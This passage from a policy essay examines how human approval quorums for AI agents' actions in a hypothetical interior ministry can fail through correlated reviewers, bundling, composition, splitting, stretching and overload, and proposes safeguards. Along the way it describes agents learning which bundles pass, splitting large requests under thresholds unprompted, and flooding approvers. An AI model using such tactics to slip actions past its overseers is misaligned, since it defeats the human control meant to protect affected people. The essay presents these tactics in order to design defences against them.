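As the approvers become more alike, every rule works more like having a single approver, and the gain from unanimity disappears. The middle column uses 0.6, roughly the average correlation Li and Hai measured between the votes of openly available AI models from different families on tasks such as checking facts and code. The typical correlation between repeated votes by the same model was about 1. The correlation between the ministry's human approvers could be higher or lower than 0.6.

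*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar problem with nine AI models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, three reviewers whose errors overlapped as much would count as about 1.7, so a ministry that buys three AI reviewers from three companies should not expect three independent opinions. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

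Unanimous approval can even be a warning sign. Li and Hai note that if approvers' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimity becomes weaker evidence that a proposal is good. A well-disguised harmful request might fool all three approvers, while one of them mistakenly objects to an honest request.

Approvers may be less careful when they know that two colleagues will also review the request. If this raised each approver's miss rate from 86.4% to 95.2%, requiring all three to approve would let through as many harmful requests as the single approver did, even if their errors were fully independent.

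The signatures on the journalist's entry are all valid even though nobody decided whether this journalist belongs on the list, because the law requires approvers to agree and cannot easily require them to think. The remedy is to send approvers fewer requests, give them different sources of information, and have each record a verdict before seeing the others'. The quorum should also depend on how serious a mistake would be. In Li and Hai's tests, setting the number of required votes by the severity of wrong approvals and wrong refusals reduced losses by about 13% compared with simple majority voting. Allowing for correlation as well brought the reduction to about 16%.

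### Bundling

Attentive approvers can also pass actions in a batch that they would have refused individually. Suppose the three approvers are a former police officer, a doctor and a former tax inspector. Agents propose to open the register of home addresses to the police, the hospitals and the tax office. Each approver badly wants access for their own profession and mildly dislikes giving it to the other two.

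| Approver | Police access | Hospital access | Tax office access | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former police officer | +5 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Doctor | −1 | +5 | −1 | +3 |
| Former tax inspector | −1 | −1 | +5 | +3 |

The approvers would reject each of the three actions two to one if they voted on them separately, but they approve the batch unanimously. The record then shows more agreement than the law requires.

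Political scientists know a close relative of this result as the Ostrogorski paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) defines its simplest form as a case in which most voters support a party that disagrees with the majority on most issues. In stronger versions, the party disagrees with the majority on every issue. The same can happen when five approvers vote on a batch of three equally important actions. Three approvers each like a different pair of the actions, and the other two dislike all three. The batch passes by three to two, although each action has only two supporters.

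In the address example, even unanimity gives no protection. If the three actions mattered equally, each approver would need to like at least two of them to accept the batch, so at least two actions would have majority support. That guarantee disappears when one action matters much more to an approver than the rest, and it is weak for large batches. A formula in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) implies that three approvers could unanimously accept 101 equally important actions when a majority favored only 26 of them.

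Bundling can also get an action approved that every approver opposes. Suppose a batch holds 49 residence permits for families who have waited months, and one order cancelling a critic's passport. An approver values each permit at +1 and the cancellation at −20. The batch totals +29, so the approver signs it after reading every line. If the approver valued the cancellation at −60, whoever composed the batch could add another dozen permits. They could also present the batch the day before the families' old permits expire, which would make it harder to refuse.

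Whoever composes the batches therefore has power over the outcome, even without a vote. Jones and colleagues measured this power by building 1,000 imaginary committees from real Americans' answers to a 2020 election survey. Each committee had 31 members and 11 issues to decide. For each one, they looked for the way of grouping the issues that would defeat the majority most often. In every committee, some grouping defeated the majority on most of the issues, usually seven or eight of the 11 and ten in the worst case.

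The person grouping the issues in this test knew every member's view of every issue, which few committee chairs do. An AI agent with access to the approvers' past decisions might come fairly close to that knowledge. Even without malicious intent, an agent rewarded for getting its proposals approved could learn which mixtures pass.

Legislatures face the same problem with omnibus bills, which combine many subjects in one vote. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no, the Washington Examiner reported. The Senate voted on the ban separately and removed it 99–1 (The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025).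 It then passed the rest of the bill 51–50 (Inside Privacy, *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*).

The comparison is imperfect because the two chambers have different members and the Senate voted after weeks of negotiation, when some senators may have just joined the winning side. Greene's account also describes inattention as much as bundling. Still, the ban probably would not have passed the House as easily if members had voted on it alone.

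The signatures on a batch are valid for the batch, but the approvers never decided whether they would accept each item without the others. The direct remedy is to let any single approver remove an item for separate decision. Barring anyone with an interest in the outcome from choosing which items go together also helps. In Jones and colleagues' model, randomly composed batches do slightly more good than harm on average, and dividing one batch at random into four roughly doubles the benefit, though dividing it deliberately can make things worse.

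### Composition

In composition, several actions are harmful only together, and approvers miss the harm because they see too few actions at once, rather than too many as in a batch. Suppose the law forbids the ministry to track people because of their politics. An agent requests the list of stewards at an opposition rally, to check that the organizers provided enough. A week later, another agent asks to match the names with passport photographs, to remove duplicate records. A third asks to load the photographs into the cameras at railway stations, to test the equipment. Each step is legal, but together they let the ministry track the stewards around the country.

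A two-of-three quorum makes this easier to miss. If the police officer and the doctor approve the first step, the doctor and the tax inspector approve the second, and the police officer and the tax inspector approve the third, every step has its two signatures. But no approver has seen all three steps. This can happen without anyone planning it, because three offices could each have an honest reason for their own request.

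All six signatures are valid, and each request is harmless by itself. But the approvers never decided whether the ministry should be able to track the stewards, because none of the requests included that question.

Showing approvers the earlier steps and their combined effect reduced harmful approvals in the experiment with 80 volunteers. But someone must first work out which steps belong together, and 10,000 proposals a day contain about 50 million possible pairs, which only an AI reviewer could search. The ministry can also apply the prohibition to the combined result, not just to each step. If no camera may hold photographs of people selected because they attended a rally, the third request fails whatever reason the agent gives.

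### Splitting

Many approval systems let small actions through and send large ones to the approvers. Suppose the approvers have signed a standing authorization for data requests that cover up to 1,000 people. The minister's staff want the records of a trade union's 12,000 members. An agent sends 13 requests, none covering more than 950 people, and every one goes through without reaching an approver.

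An agent can also split an act over time. If blocking a passport for more than 30 days requires a quorum, the agent can block it for 30 days and renew the block each month. After a year, the ministry has in effect taken the passport away without anyone approving it.

People have long done this. Some bank customers divide cash deposits to avoid a reporting limit, which is a crime in itself under US law. AI agents make splitting easier. A clerk who had to fill in 13 forms might complain or ask why, while an agent can send 13 requests as easily as one. An agent might even start splitting requests without being told to, if it has learned that only large requests have to wait.

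The only signatures involved are those on the standing authorization, and they remain valid. The approvers decided that small requests are safe enough to skip reviewing, but they never decided whether the ministry should have the union's membership records. Lowering the limit to 100 people would hardly help, because the agent could then send 120 requests. The ministry needs a *cumulative cap*, a limit on the total done under the authorization. The total has to include requests from all agents, because otherwise 13 agents could send one request each.

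### Stretching

A standing authorization can also fail because officials keep applying it to new kinds of cases. Suppose the approvers let the ministry block the passports of "members of smuggling gangs and those who assist them". In the first year, it blocks drivers and forgers. Later it adds a landlord who rented rooms to a gang, then a lawyer who defended one of its members, and then a journalist who interviewed a smuggler and wouldn't give a name. Each new case resembles the one before it, but the journalist has almost nothing in common with the drivers.

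One example is the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which the US Congress passed on September 14, 2001, three days after the Al Qaeda attacks. It allowed the president to use force against anyone the president determined had carried out or aided the attacks, or had harbored those responsible.

Congress had tried to keep the authorization narrow. The White House's draft would also have let the president "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", according to *Authorization For Use Of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (Grimmett, 2006), a history from Congress's research service. Key legislators objected, and Congress left that power out. The Senate then approved the text 98–0 and the House 420–1. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, called it "broad enough" for the president's needs and "tight enough" to protect constitutional limits,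 according to The Nation's *2 Decades of Military Force Got Us Nowhere*.

But the text had no end date, no geographical limit and no list of enemies (testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, 2021). The House had also voted down a proposal that the president report on its use every 60 days.

*Presidential References to the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Weed, 2018) describes how officials extended the authorization. They first read it to cover "associated forces", meaning groups that fought alongside Al Qaeda or the Taliban, but not groups that only shared their goals. In 2016, the Obama administration used this reading to justify the campaign it had begun against the Islamic State in 2014. It argued that the authorization had applied to the group's predecessor in 2004, when the predecessor was part of Al Qaeda or associated with it, and that the group's later change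 of name and break with Al Qaeda did not remove that authority. Congress had also funded the campaign.

None of these steps is absurd, but together they turned a law about the people behind one attack into permission to fight an organization that had split from them. Grimmett notes that the president's lawyers also cited the law to justify electronic surveillance without the normally required permission from a special court. By 2021, presidents had invoked it for operations in 22 countries, according to a count by Stephanie Savell of Brown University reported in The Nation.

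Lawyers disagree about how much of this was improper. The summary of *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Dixon, 2026) describes successive administrations as stretching the law "beyond any reasonable interpretation". *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* (Goldsmith, 2026) agrees that many members of Congress thought they were authorizing force only against those with a real link to the attacks. But Goldsmith considers the law less important today, partly because presidents now rely on broad readings of their own constitutional powers and Congress has quietly approved the wider war by other means. If that is right, tighter wording in 2001 might have prevented less than critics hope.

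Still, the votes of 2001 remain valid. *Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026) confirms that the law was in force in September 2026. By then, most of the people who voted for it had left office. They had approved force against the attackers and those who helped them, and had never voted on a campaign that began 13 years later. They are on record as refusing the broader White House wording, but presidents read the narrower text broadly anyway.

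Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, recommends that any replacement limit the time, the places and the enemy, and bar the president from adding associated forces. The ministry's equivalents are an expiry date and a closed list of the kinds of people it may target. If the minister's staff decide whether a lawyer "assists" a gang, they can widen the authorization themselves, so doubtful cases should go back to the approvers.

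### Whether approving a bundle means consenting to its parts

A defender of batch approval could say that much of this worry is misplaced. Nobody forced the doctor to accept police access to home addresses. The doctor read the list, disliked one part, and judged the whole worth having. On this view, the approvers consented to everything in the batch, even the items they would have refused separately.

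The law largely works this way. Grimmett notes that US presidents often sign bills containing provisions they disagree with. They may object in a written statement, but the statement doesn't change the law, and the whole bill binds them. Compromise would be impossible if everyone could later disown the parts they disliked. Some decisions also belong together. Jones and colleagues point out that a legislature that votes on everything separately might hire more teachers and then reject the taxes needed to pay them.

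Voting item by item can also leave most people dissatisfied. In the example with five approvers, separate votes would reject all three actions, although three approvers would rather have all three than none. This is Anscombe's paradox, which *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) illustrates with a similar case. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a result that rules out the paradox when, on average, at least three-quarters of voters are on the winning side of each issue. The paradox is therefore not a reason to prefer a batch for routine permits on which the approvers nearly always agree.

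Approving a batch is real consent, as the defender says. It makes the actions lawful, and the approvers should answer for all of them. But a quorum is supposed to ensure that at least two people think each action should happen, and approval of a batch doesn't show that, because the doctor may sign even if she thinks police access is wrong.

The comparison with political compromise is also weaker than it looks, because legislators bargain over what their own voters will gain and lose, while approvers hold the power to refuse partly to protect people who have no part in the decision. In the address example, every action scores +3 when the three approvers' values are added up, so the batch counts as a success, but the sum leaves out everyone whose address is in the register. The critic who loses a passport gets nothing from the 49 families' permits, and it seems wrong for an approver to trade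 one for the other.

Legislators can usually propose changes to a bill. Senators could remove the AI ban and keep the budget, but an approver who can only accept or reject a whole batch can't remove one action and keep the rest.

The consent argument is even weaker for the other mechanisms. Someone who signs without reading is responsible for the result but has hardly exercised judgment. In composition and splitting, the approvers never saw a document that described the whole act. The strongest case for consent to stretching is that Congress knowingly let the president determine who was responsible for the attacks. That delegation covers honest doubts about who helped Al Qaeda in 2001, but it is weak evidence that Congress agreed to the use of force against every later enemy.

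The ministry should therefore hold its approvers responsible for everything they sign, including the parts they disliked. This is fair only if any one approver can remove the critic's passport from the batch without delaying the families' permits.

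## Choosing which actions need their own approval

Some actions should never be approved as part of a batch. Whoever chooses these actions also decides which others the approvers will never review individually. The approvers should therefore adopt written rules for making this choice, and neither the minister nor an agent should be able to change those rules alone.

### A sorting procedure

The procedure puts every kind of action into one of four groups. The quorum decides some actions one at a time. Others go into a batch or fall under a standing authorization. The ministry forbids the rest, so its systems offer no way to approve them.

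Before sorting an action, the designer should describe it by its effects, because its name can mislead. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, recounts an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot air-defense battery shot down a friendly aircraft, the US Army put its launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the order automatically started an engagement, and a Patriot battery hit a second friendly aircraft. A designer sorting actions by name would have classed "bring launchers to ready" as a harmless preparation.

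The designer then asks these questions in order and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Does the law prohibit the action whoever approves it, or would it disable the approval system? Forbid it.
2. Does it change who may approve later actions, or what they see? It needs its own approval.
3. Does it use force, detain someone, or lead directly to either? It needs its own approval.
4. Would the ministry be unable to undo it before someone suffers serious harm? It needs its own approval, unless an independent body has already decided the same case.
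5. Does it affect many people or a lot of money, counting related actions together? It needs its own approval above a set threshold.
6. Is it new? It needs its own approval until the quorum has decided enough similar cases to describe them well.
7. For anything left, would an approver want to see the items? If so, use a batch. If a description is enough to separate good actions from bad ones, use a standing authorization.

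An action that fits no entry gets its own approval. An AI reviewer may move an action to stricter treatment but never to looser treatment. Applied to the ministry, the procedure gives results like these:

| Action | What settles it | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a permit for someone with no criminal record | Easy to reverse, easy to describe | Standing authorization |
| Cancel expired passports | Harmless if the list is right, so someone should look at the list | Batch |
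| Give police one person's address under a court warrant | A judge has already decided the case | Batch |
| Cancel a valid passport | Nobody can give back a missed journey | Own approval |
| Put a journalist on a watch list | May lead to detention | Own approval |
| Give police the records of a union's 12,000 members | Irreversible and large | Own approval |
| Rewrite the AI reviewer's instructions | Changes what approvers see | Own approval |
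| Load rally stewards' photographs into station cameras | The law prohibits political tracking | Forbidden |
| Let an agent sign with an approver's login | Disables the quorum | Forbidden |

Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. Giving the police an address can't be undone, even though a deleted record can be restored from a backup. The exception for cases that a judge has decided is also only as reliable as the judge's review, and by the Utah researchers' figures, half of such reviews took three minutes or less.

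A familiar action can count as new when the conditions are unfamiliar. According to ARI, the image-recognition software in Maven, a US military AI system, was at first trained only on imagery of the Middle East. When the military tried to use it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine, it was of little use until it was trained on Ukrainian satellite images. A model's confidence may not drop in unfamiliar conditions. ARI wants suppliers of military AI to document the uses for which their systems have not been validated, and an approval system could treat all such uses as new.

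The forbidden group should stay short, because a ban may block something the ministry urgently needs in a flood or an epidemic.

### What a separate review is worth

Where the harm is a matter of money, the designer can check the sorting with a simple calculation. A separate review pays when

chance of harm × gain in catch rate × size of harm > cost of the review.

Suppose one in 10,000 actions of some kind is harmful, the harm is $50 million, and separate review raises the catch rate from 5% to 50%. The 5% is about what Anthropic's testers caught after 50 or more prompts. The 50% is a guess, though volunteers who saw requests in plain language did about that well. The expected harm is $5,000 per action, and the review prevents 45% of it, which is worth $2,250. If the review takes about $100 of staff time, it is worth far more than it costs. If the harm is only $10,000, the same review is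 worth 45 cents, and the ministry would spend more than $200 to prevent each dollar of harm. At these rates, the review breaks even when the harm is about $2.2 million.

The gain in catch rate matters as much as the size of the harm, and it depends on what checks are already in place:

| Catch rate without and with the review | Size of harm | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 50% | $50 million | $2,250 |
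| 5% to 13.6% | $50 million | $430 |
| 89% to 89.6% | $50 million | $30 |
| 5% to 50% | $10,000 | $0.45 |

The third row keeps the AI reviewer and adds a person who clicks through prompts, as in Anthropic's planted-command experiment. Paying $100 for that person would be a waste even with $50 million at stake. Spending the money on a better summary or more time per decision would make more sense.

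Reviews have costs beyond staff time. If approvers wrongly refuse 3% of harmless actions, and each refusal costs an applicant $1,000, that adds an average of $30 per harmless action. Delays add more. Each review also takes attention away from the others. If 100 separate reviews a day each raise the catch rate by 45 percentage points, and 300 hurried ones each raise it by 10, the 100 reviews prevent 50% more harm than the 300, assuming all the actions are equally risky.

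The test's weak point is the chance of harm, which nobody knows well. If the true figure is one in 100,000, the $2,250 becomes $225 and the review is still worth its cost. At one in a million, it becomes $22.50 and the review is no longer worth it. I would therefore trust the test to identify the obvious cases at either end, but not to rank the ones in the middle.

### Actions that no price fits

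The cost test fails badly on the actions the quorum most needs to see. A government critic whose passport is cancelled misses a conference and pays a lawyer, losing perhaps $10,000. The test would put the benefit of reviewing the cancellation separately at 45 cents, and so would send it to a batch. That calculation leaves out the harm to the country when other critics stop speaking out.

A designer could try to include that loss. Suppose a seizure of power would do $10 trillion of harm. If one cancellation in ten billion contributes decisively to such a seizure, separate review is worth $450, which is more than it costs. At one in a trillion, it is worth only $4.50, which is less than it costs. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to know which figure is right, so the result depends on who chooses the figure, and in the ministry that person may work for the minister.

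How the ministry sorts actions also affects the chance of abuse. A faulty agent makes about as many mistakes whichever group its actions fall in, but a minister who wants to abuse the system will look for the actions that nobody reviews. If the ministry moves passport cancellations into batches because abuse has been rare, abuse becomes easier. The ministry can pay compensation and correct its list after an ordinary mistake, but the people who would make the correction may be gone after a seizure of power.

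These actions therefore need their own approval by rule, whatever the result of the cost test. The ministry's list would include detention, the use of force, cancelling any valid passport, access to the membership records of parties, unions and religious groups, changes to the electoral roll, and anything that affects the approvers.

Requiring separate approval for every cancellation of a valid passport seems better than requiring it only when the passport belongs to a politician or a journalist. The narrower rule would miss a critic who isn't famous yet, and the ministry would need a register of journalists, which would be dangerous for it to keep. The broader rule also covers some routine cases, such as a passport issued with the wrong birth date, but that seems acceptable as long as there are few of them.

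### When the list is too long for the approvers

The list has to fit the time approvers have. They also have to read batches, so suppose that takes a third of their day and leaves time for 120 separate decisions instead of 180. If 150 actions a day need their own approval, the backlog grows by 30 a day. After 20 working days, 600 actions are waiting, and a new one waits five working days.

The ministry can let the actions wait, or it can move some of them into batches. Applicants complain about delays, but the risks of batching stay hidden until something goes wrong, so officials under pressure will probably move actions into batches too readily.

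The cost test can help with actions whose harm has a dollar value. For a harm of $50 million, separate review is worth $2,150 after staff costs, so the ministry should relax that requirement only if a week's delay costs more. For a harm of $3 million, review is worth $35 after staff costs, and a week's delay could easily cost an applicant more, so the ministry should move that kind of action to a batch first. Actions on the list by rule should wait for separate review, however long the backlog. If they alone exceed 120 a day, the ministry needs more approvers, and it should appoint them in the same independent way as the first three.

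Someone may also overload the approvers on purpose. A minister's office that wants the list relaxed could have its agents submit hundreds of dull proposals that each need separate approval. If each office had a daily limit on proposals, this tactic would delay only that office's own work. A proposal should never go ahead just because its waiting period has expired. Any relaxation of the list should require a decision by the quorum and lapse after a few weeks.

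Urgent cases need a temporary measure that the ministry can undo. An agent might block a stolen passport for a day under a standing authorization, while the permanent cancellation has to wait until the quorum approves it.

### Thresholds that count the total

An agent can stay under a threshold for single actions by splitting a large action into smaller ones, so the scale test has to use running totals. Suppose a data request needs separate approval if it would bring the ministry's 30-day total for any one organization to 1,000 members' records. An agent that requests 950 union members' records gets them, but a second request for another 950 would bring the total to 1,900, so it goes to the quorum. For passports, the total could be the number of days in a year that one person's passport has been blocked. With a 30-day limit, a second month-long block would go to the approvers.

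The 30 days should be the most recent 30, not a calendar month. Otherwise an agent can take 950 records on the last day of May and 950 more on the first of June. The ministry also needs one total for each person or organization affected and another for the whole ministry, because a small number of requests about each of 200 organizations may still add up to a very large search.

Totals matter for honest mistakes too. A wrongly renewed permit might do $10,000 of harm, which doesn't justify a separate review. But if a faulty rule makes an agent repeat the mistake 5,000 times before anyone notices, the harm is $50 million. The cost test should therefore use the total harm that could build up before someone finds the fault. With a break-even point of $2.2 million, a human should do a separate review after about 220 such actions.

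### Live face recognition in the EU

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets two levels of approval for live remote biometric identification, an intrusive police tool that compares people passing a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. Article 5 bans the police from using it in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child, preventing an imminent threat to life, or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must still authorize each permitted use in advance and limit its duration, its area and the people sought. In an urgent case the police may start first, but they must request authorization within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

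A single "use" could still cover a railway station for several days, so the judge is granting a narrow standing authorization. Matches are controlled more finely, since under Article 14 nobody may act on one until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If cameras scan 50,000 faces and report ten matches, the police need 20 checks instead of 100,000. The ministry could likewise require one approval to run a system and another to act on what it finds.

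But the exceptions are wide. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, which covers most of the ways an interior ministry would use the technology. The Act also excludes military and national security uses.

The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025. Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of system until December 2027 at the latest. Anyone citing the two-person check as binding law should confirm the date it takes effect.

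### Court orders for each target or one certification a year

US surveillance law has both a fine-grained and a coarse form of approval for much the same act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains how they differ. Under Title I of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government applies to a special court for each target. An official swears to the facts that make the target a foreign power or its agent and states how long the surveillance will last. A judge then decides whether there is probable cause.

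Section 702 of the same act covers foreigners believed to be outside the United States. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification, with procedures for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it. The court reviews these procedures and can authorize surveillance for up to a year, and the agencies then choose the targets themselves.

The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, estimates 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. The court issued three Section 702 orders that year, according to the news site ExecutiveGov, or roughly one for every 117,000 targets. If a judge spent an hour on each target, the work would need about 175 full-time judges. The court has 11, so requiring individual orders would in practice mean far fewer targets.

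Supporters of Section 702 would regard that as a serious loss. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the government credits it with information behind more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. The article adds that the warrant that critics want would protect only Americans, so the government could still search foreigners' messages without one. Lawmakers have accepted the coarser approval for foreigners, who can't vote them out. A ministry that sorts its own actions should watch for the same habit, since it is easy to decide that actions affecting foreigners or prisoners don't need their own approval.

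Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continues because the law keeps existing authorizations in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants stronger privacy protection, dates the latest certifications to March 17, 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. After that, the government will generally need individual orders unless Congress acts. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden opposed doing so without major reforms. In mid-November, it was unclear whether the renewal would be part of the annual defense bill.

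### Batch searches at the FBI

Under Section 702, the government collects messages that Americans send to a foreign target, and the FBI can then, in a separate step, search the collection for an American's name or email address. In a batch query, the FBI runs many search terms at once with one justification for all of them, according to a law firm's newsletter, *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022).

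A large batch can be reasonable, but a single reason must apply to every item in it. The newsletter describes a set of about 1.9 million search terms, all connected with possible victims of foreign hackers who had attacked critical infrastructure. The same reason applied to every term, and the Justice Department reviewed the searches and found that they followed the rules.

The Justice Department's inspector general describes a marked rise in improper FBI searches from about 2016. Many were part of large batches, where one bad search parameter could produce many violations. In 2018, the surveillance court found that the FBI's search procedures, as the bureau applied them, violated both the statute and the Constitution. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the FBI also searched the system for information about January 6 defendants, the 2020 George Floyd protests and a member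 of the House Intelligence Committee.

The approval requirement for FBI batch searches became stricter over time. A 2018 proposal described by Lawfare required an FBI attorney's approval before anyone reviewed what certain batches had returned. The 2024 procedures require it before anyone runs a batch, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Approval before the search seems better, because an attorney who knows a search found something useful may be reluctant to call it improper. A government fact sheet, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, adds that FBI attorneys must now approve searches about Americans in advance, and that the Justice Department reviews every one within 180 days.

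The FBI made 2,964,643 searches about Americans in 2021, according to The Record. That is about 8,100 a day, close to the ministry's volume. Another government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives 119,383 for 2022, 57,094 for 2023, 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025. The 2025 total is about 20 a day, few enough for an attorney to consider each one.

Most of this fall came before the 2024 law, so the law can't explain it. The FBI had changed its systems in 2021, and huge cyber batches had probably inflated that year's count. ODNI attributes the recent low numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to caution among staff. Still, the history suggests that a ministry shouldn't treat its 10,000 proposals a day as fixed, since some may exist only because proposing takes no effort. The FBI may also have stopped making some useful searches, though, and no one can tell from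 the totals whether it has.

Approval by an FBI attorney is an adequate safeguard against careless searches but a weak one against a director who wants to know about a critic, because the attorney also works for the FBI. In February 2025, a federal district court went further and held that the government needs a court's approval for each search that uses an American's identifiers, unless an established exception applies. The case was on appeal when the Congressional Research Service described it in *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

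### Five seconds per target

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt.

According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Part of the evidence is a laboratory study of drivers taking in the traffic around an automated car. A weapons operator has a harder task, because it may be impossible to see whether a man is a fighter. ARI also argues that manual and automatic modes hardly differ when the operator has ten seconds or less, since that is too little time to absorb a recommendation and override it. By that reasoning, five seconds is also too short.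 ARI concedes that the minimum doesn't guarantee real oversight, but argues that training and better displays are useless without it.

The proposal also doesn't limit volume. At five seconds each, one person could clear 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. Requiring two people to approve wouldn't slow this down, because both could work at the same time. The volunteers who saw an action's combined effect took about 33 seconds per decision, and at that pace 1,000 targets would take more than nine hours. The law should therefore combine a minimum time per decision with a maximum number of decisions per person per shift. It should also prohibit the five-second periods for different targets from overlapping, or an operator with ten requests on the screen could approve all ten after a single five-second wait.

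The more valuable part of the proposal may be its default, which makes human approval the norm and requires anyone who wants to remove it to justify doing so. But the waiver lets a commander switch off this check, so using it changes who approves later actions. Under the sorting procedure, the waiver would need the quorum's own approval, and a notice to Congress cannot replace that approval if it arrives after the attack.

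### Looser approval for agents with a good record

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes several tiers of oversight: approval at set checkpoints, live monitoring by someone who can intervene, review in batches, and oversight with help from AI. The risk, reversibility and sensitivity of an action determine which tier it needs. The document also cites a Singapore government framework that calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and anything beyond limits the user has set.

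These triggers overlap with the tests for reversibility and novelty. None specifically covers actions that change who may approve later actions, although "high-stakes" could include them. The omission makes sense for a company, which mainly worries that an agent will do something the company doesn't want, but a ministry also has to worry that the minister will want the agent to do something improper.

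The Singapore Consensus also recommends *graduated autonomy*, in which an agent that has proved reliable needs less approval. This is sensible for permit renewals, but proving reliability takes a long record. If an agent makes no harmful mistakes in 3,000 actions, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate of harmful mistakes is below one in 1,000. Reaching the same confidence for one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 actions without a harmful mistake, and someone has to check them well enough to notice if there was one.

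Even a perfect record does not justify relaxing approval for actions that a rule puts on the list. It shows that the agent reliably does what officials ask, and such an agent will cancel a critic's passport if they ask it to.

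## Signing many actions at once

After the ministry sets aside the actions that need individual approval, many remain that approvers ought to see but can't review one at a time. One signature can fairly cover a list of these actions if four conditions hold.

The items in a batch must be alike enough that approving each one has much the same consequence. The same kind of fact must also decide every item. Approvers can check whether each passport on a list expired before June 1, but whether a holder threatens public order needs a separate judgment in each case. The ministry must be able to undo a mistake when someone finds it. Any single approver must have a *removal right*, the power to take an item out for separate decision while the rest goes ahead.

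The first two conditions make a few items fairly representative of the rest. The third limits the damage from mistakes that nobody notices in time. The right to remove items guards against bundling, such as slipping a critic's passport in among families' residence permits.

Each approver must be able to remove an item from the batch without the others' agreement. If removal took a majority and only one of the three approvers spotted the critic's passport, the other two could sign the whole batch over that approver's objection. A removed item still needs two signatures, so a single approver can't veto it but can make the others review it separately.

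### Consent calendars and single-subject rules

Many US city councils and school boards already approve routine business, such as last month's minutes and small contracts, in batches. They put the items on a *consent calendar* and pass them all with one vote and no debate. Before the vote, any member can usually pull an item off the list for separate discussion.

A *motion to divide the question* does the same for a proposal with several parts. Under Robert's Rules of Order, the manual that many US organizations use for meetings, a member can ask for separate votes on parts that could each stand alone, and a majority decides whether to allow it. If the proposal joins resolutions on unrelated subjects, one member's demand is enough. The ministry should apply this second rule to all its batches.

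Both devices depend on somebody noticing the item. A *single-subject rule* works earlier, by limiting what anyone may bundle. More than 40 US state constitutions limit each bill to one subject. Congress has no such rule, which is one reason a budget bill could include a ban on state AI regulation.

A drafter can make a subject as broad as they like. "Passports", for example, covers both the expired passports and the critic's. The ministry's version should therefore require the same action and the same reason for every item in a batch. If the reason for a list needs the word "and", the list should probably be split into two batches.

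### 300,000 refusals in 100 hours

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the investigative news organization ProPublica used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe how doctors at the insurer Cigna did this in bulk. A computer compared the test or treatment in each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. It sent the mismatches to company doctors, who signed the refusals in batches. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

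In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One doctor refused 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that average. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took ten seconds.

PxDx also made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims it would otherwise have paid. Processing a refusal the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had paid many small claims instead. One internal presentation estimated that adding a certain nerve test to the list would let Cigna refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per claim, less than the cost of an ordinary refusal. The ministry should expect a similar effect, because the effort of getting approval currently discourages petty or spiteful actions, and batch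 approval removes most of that effort.

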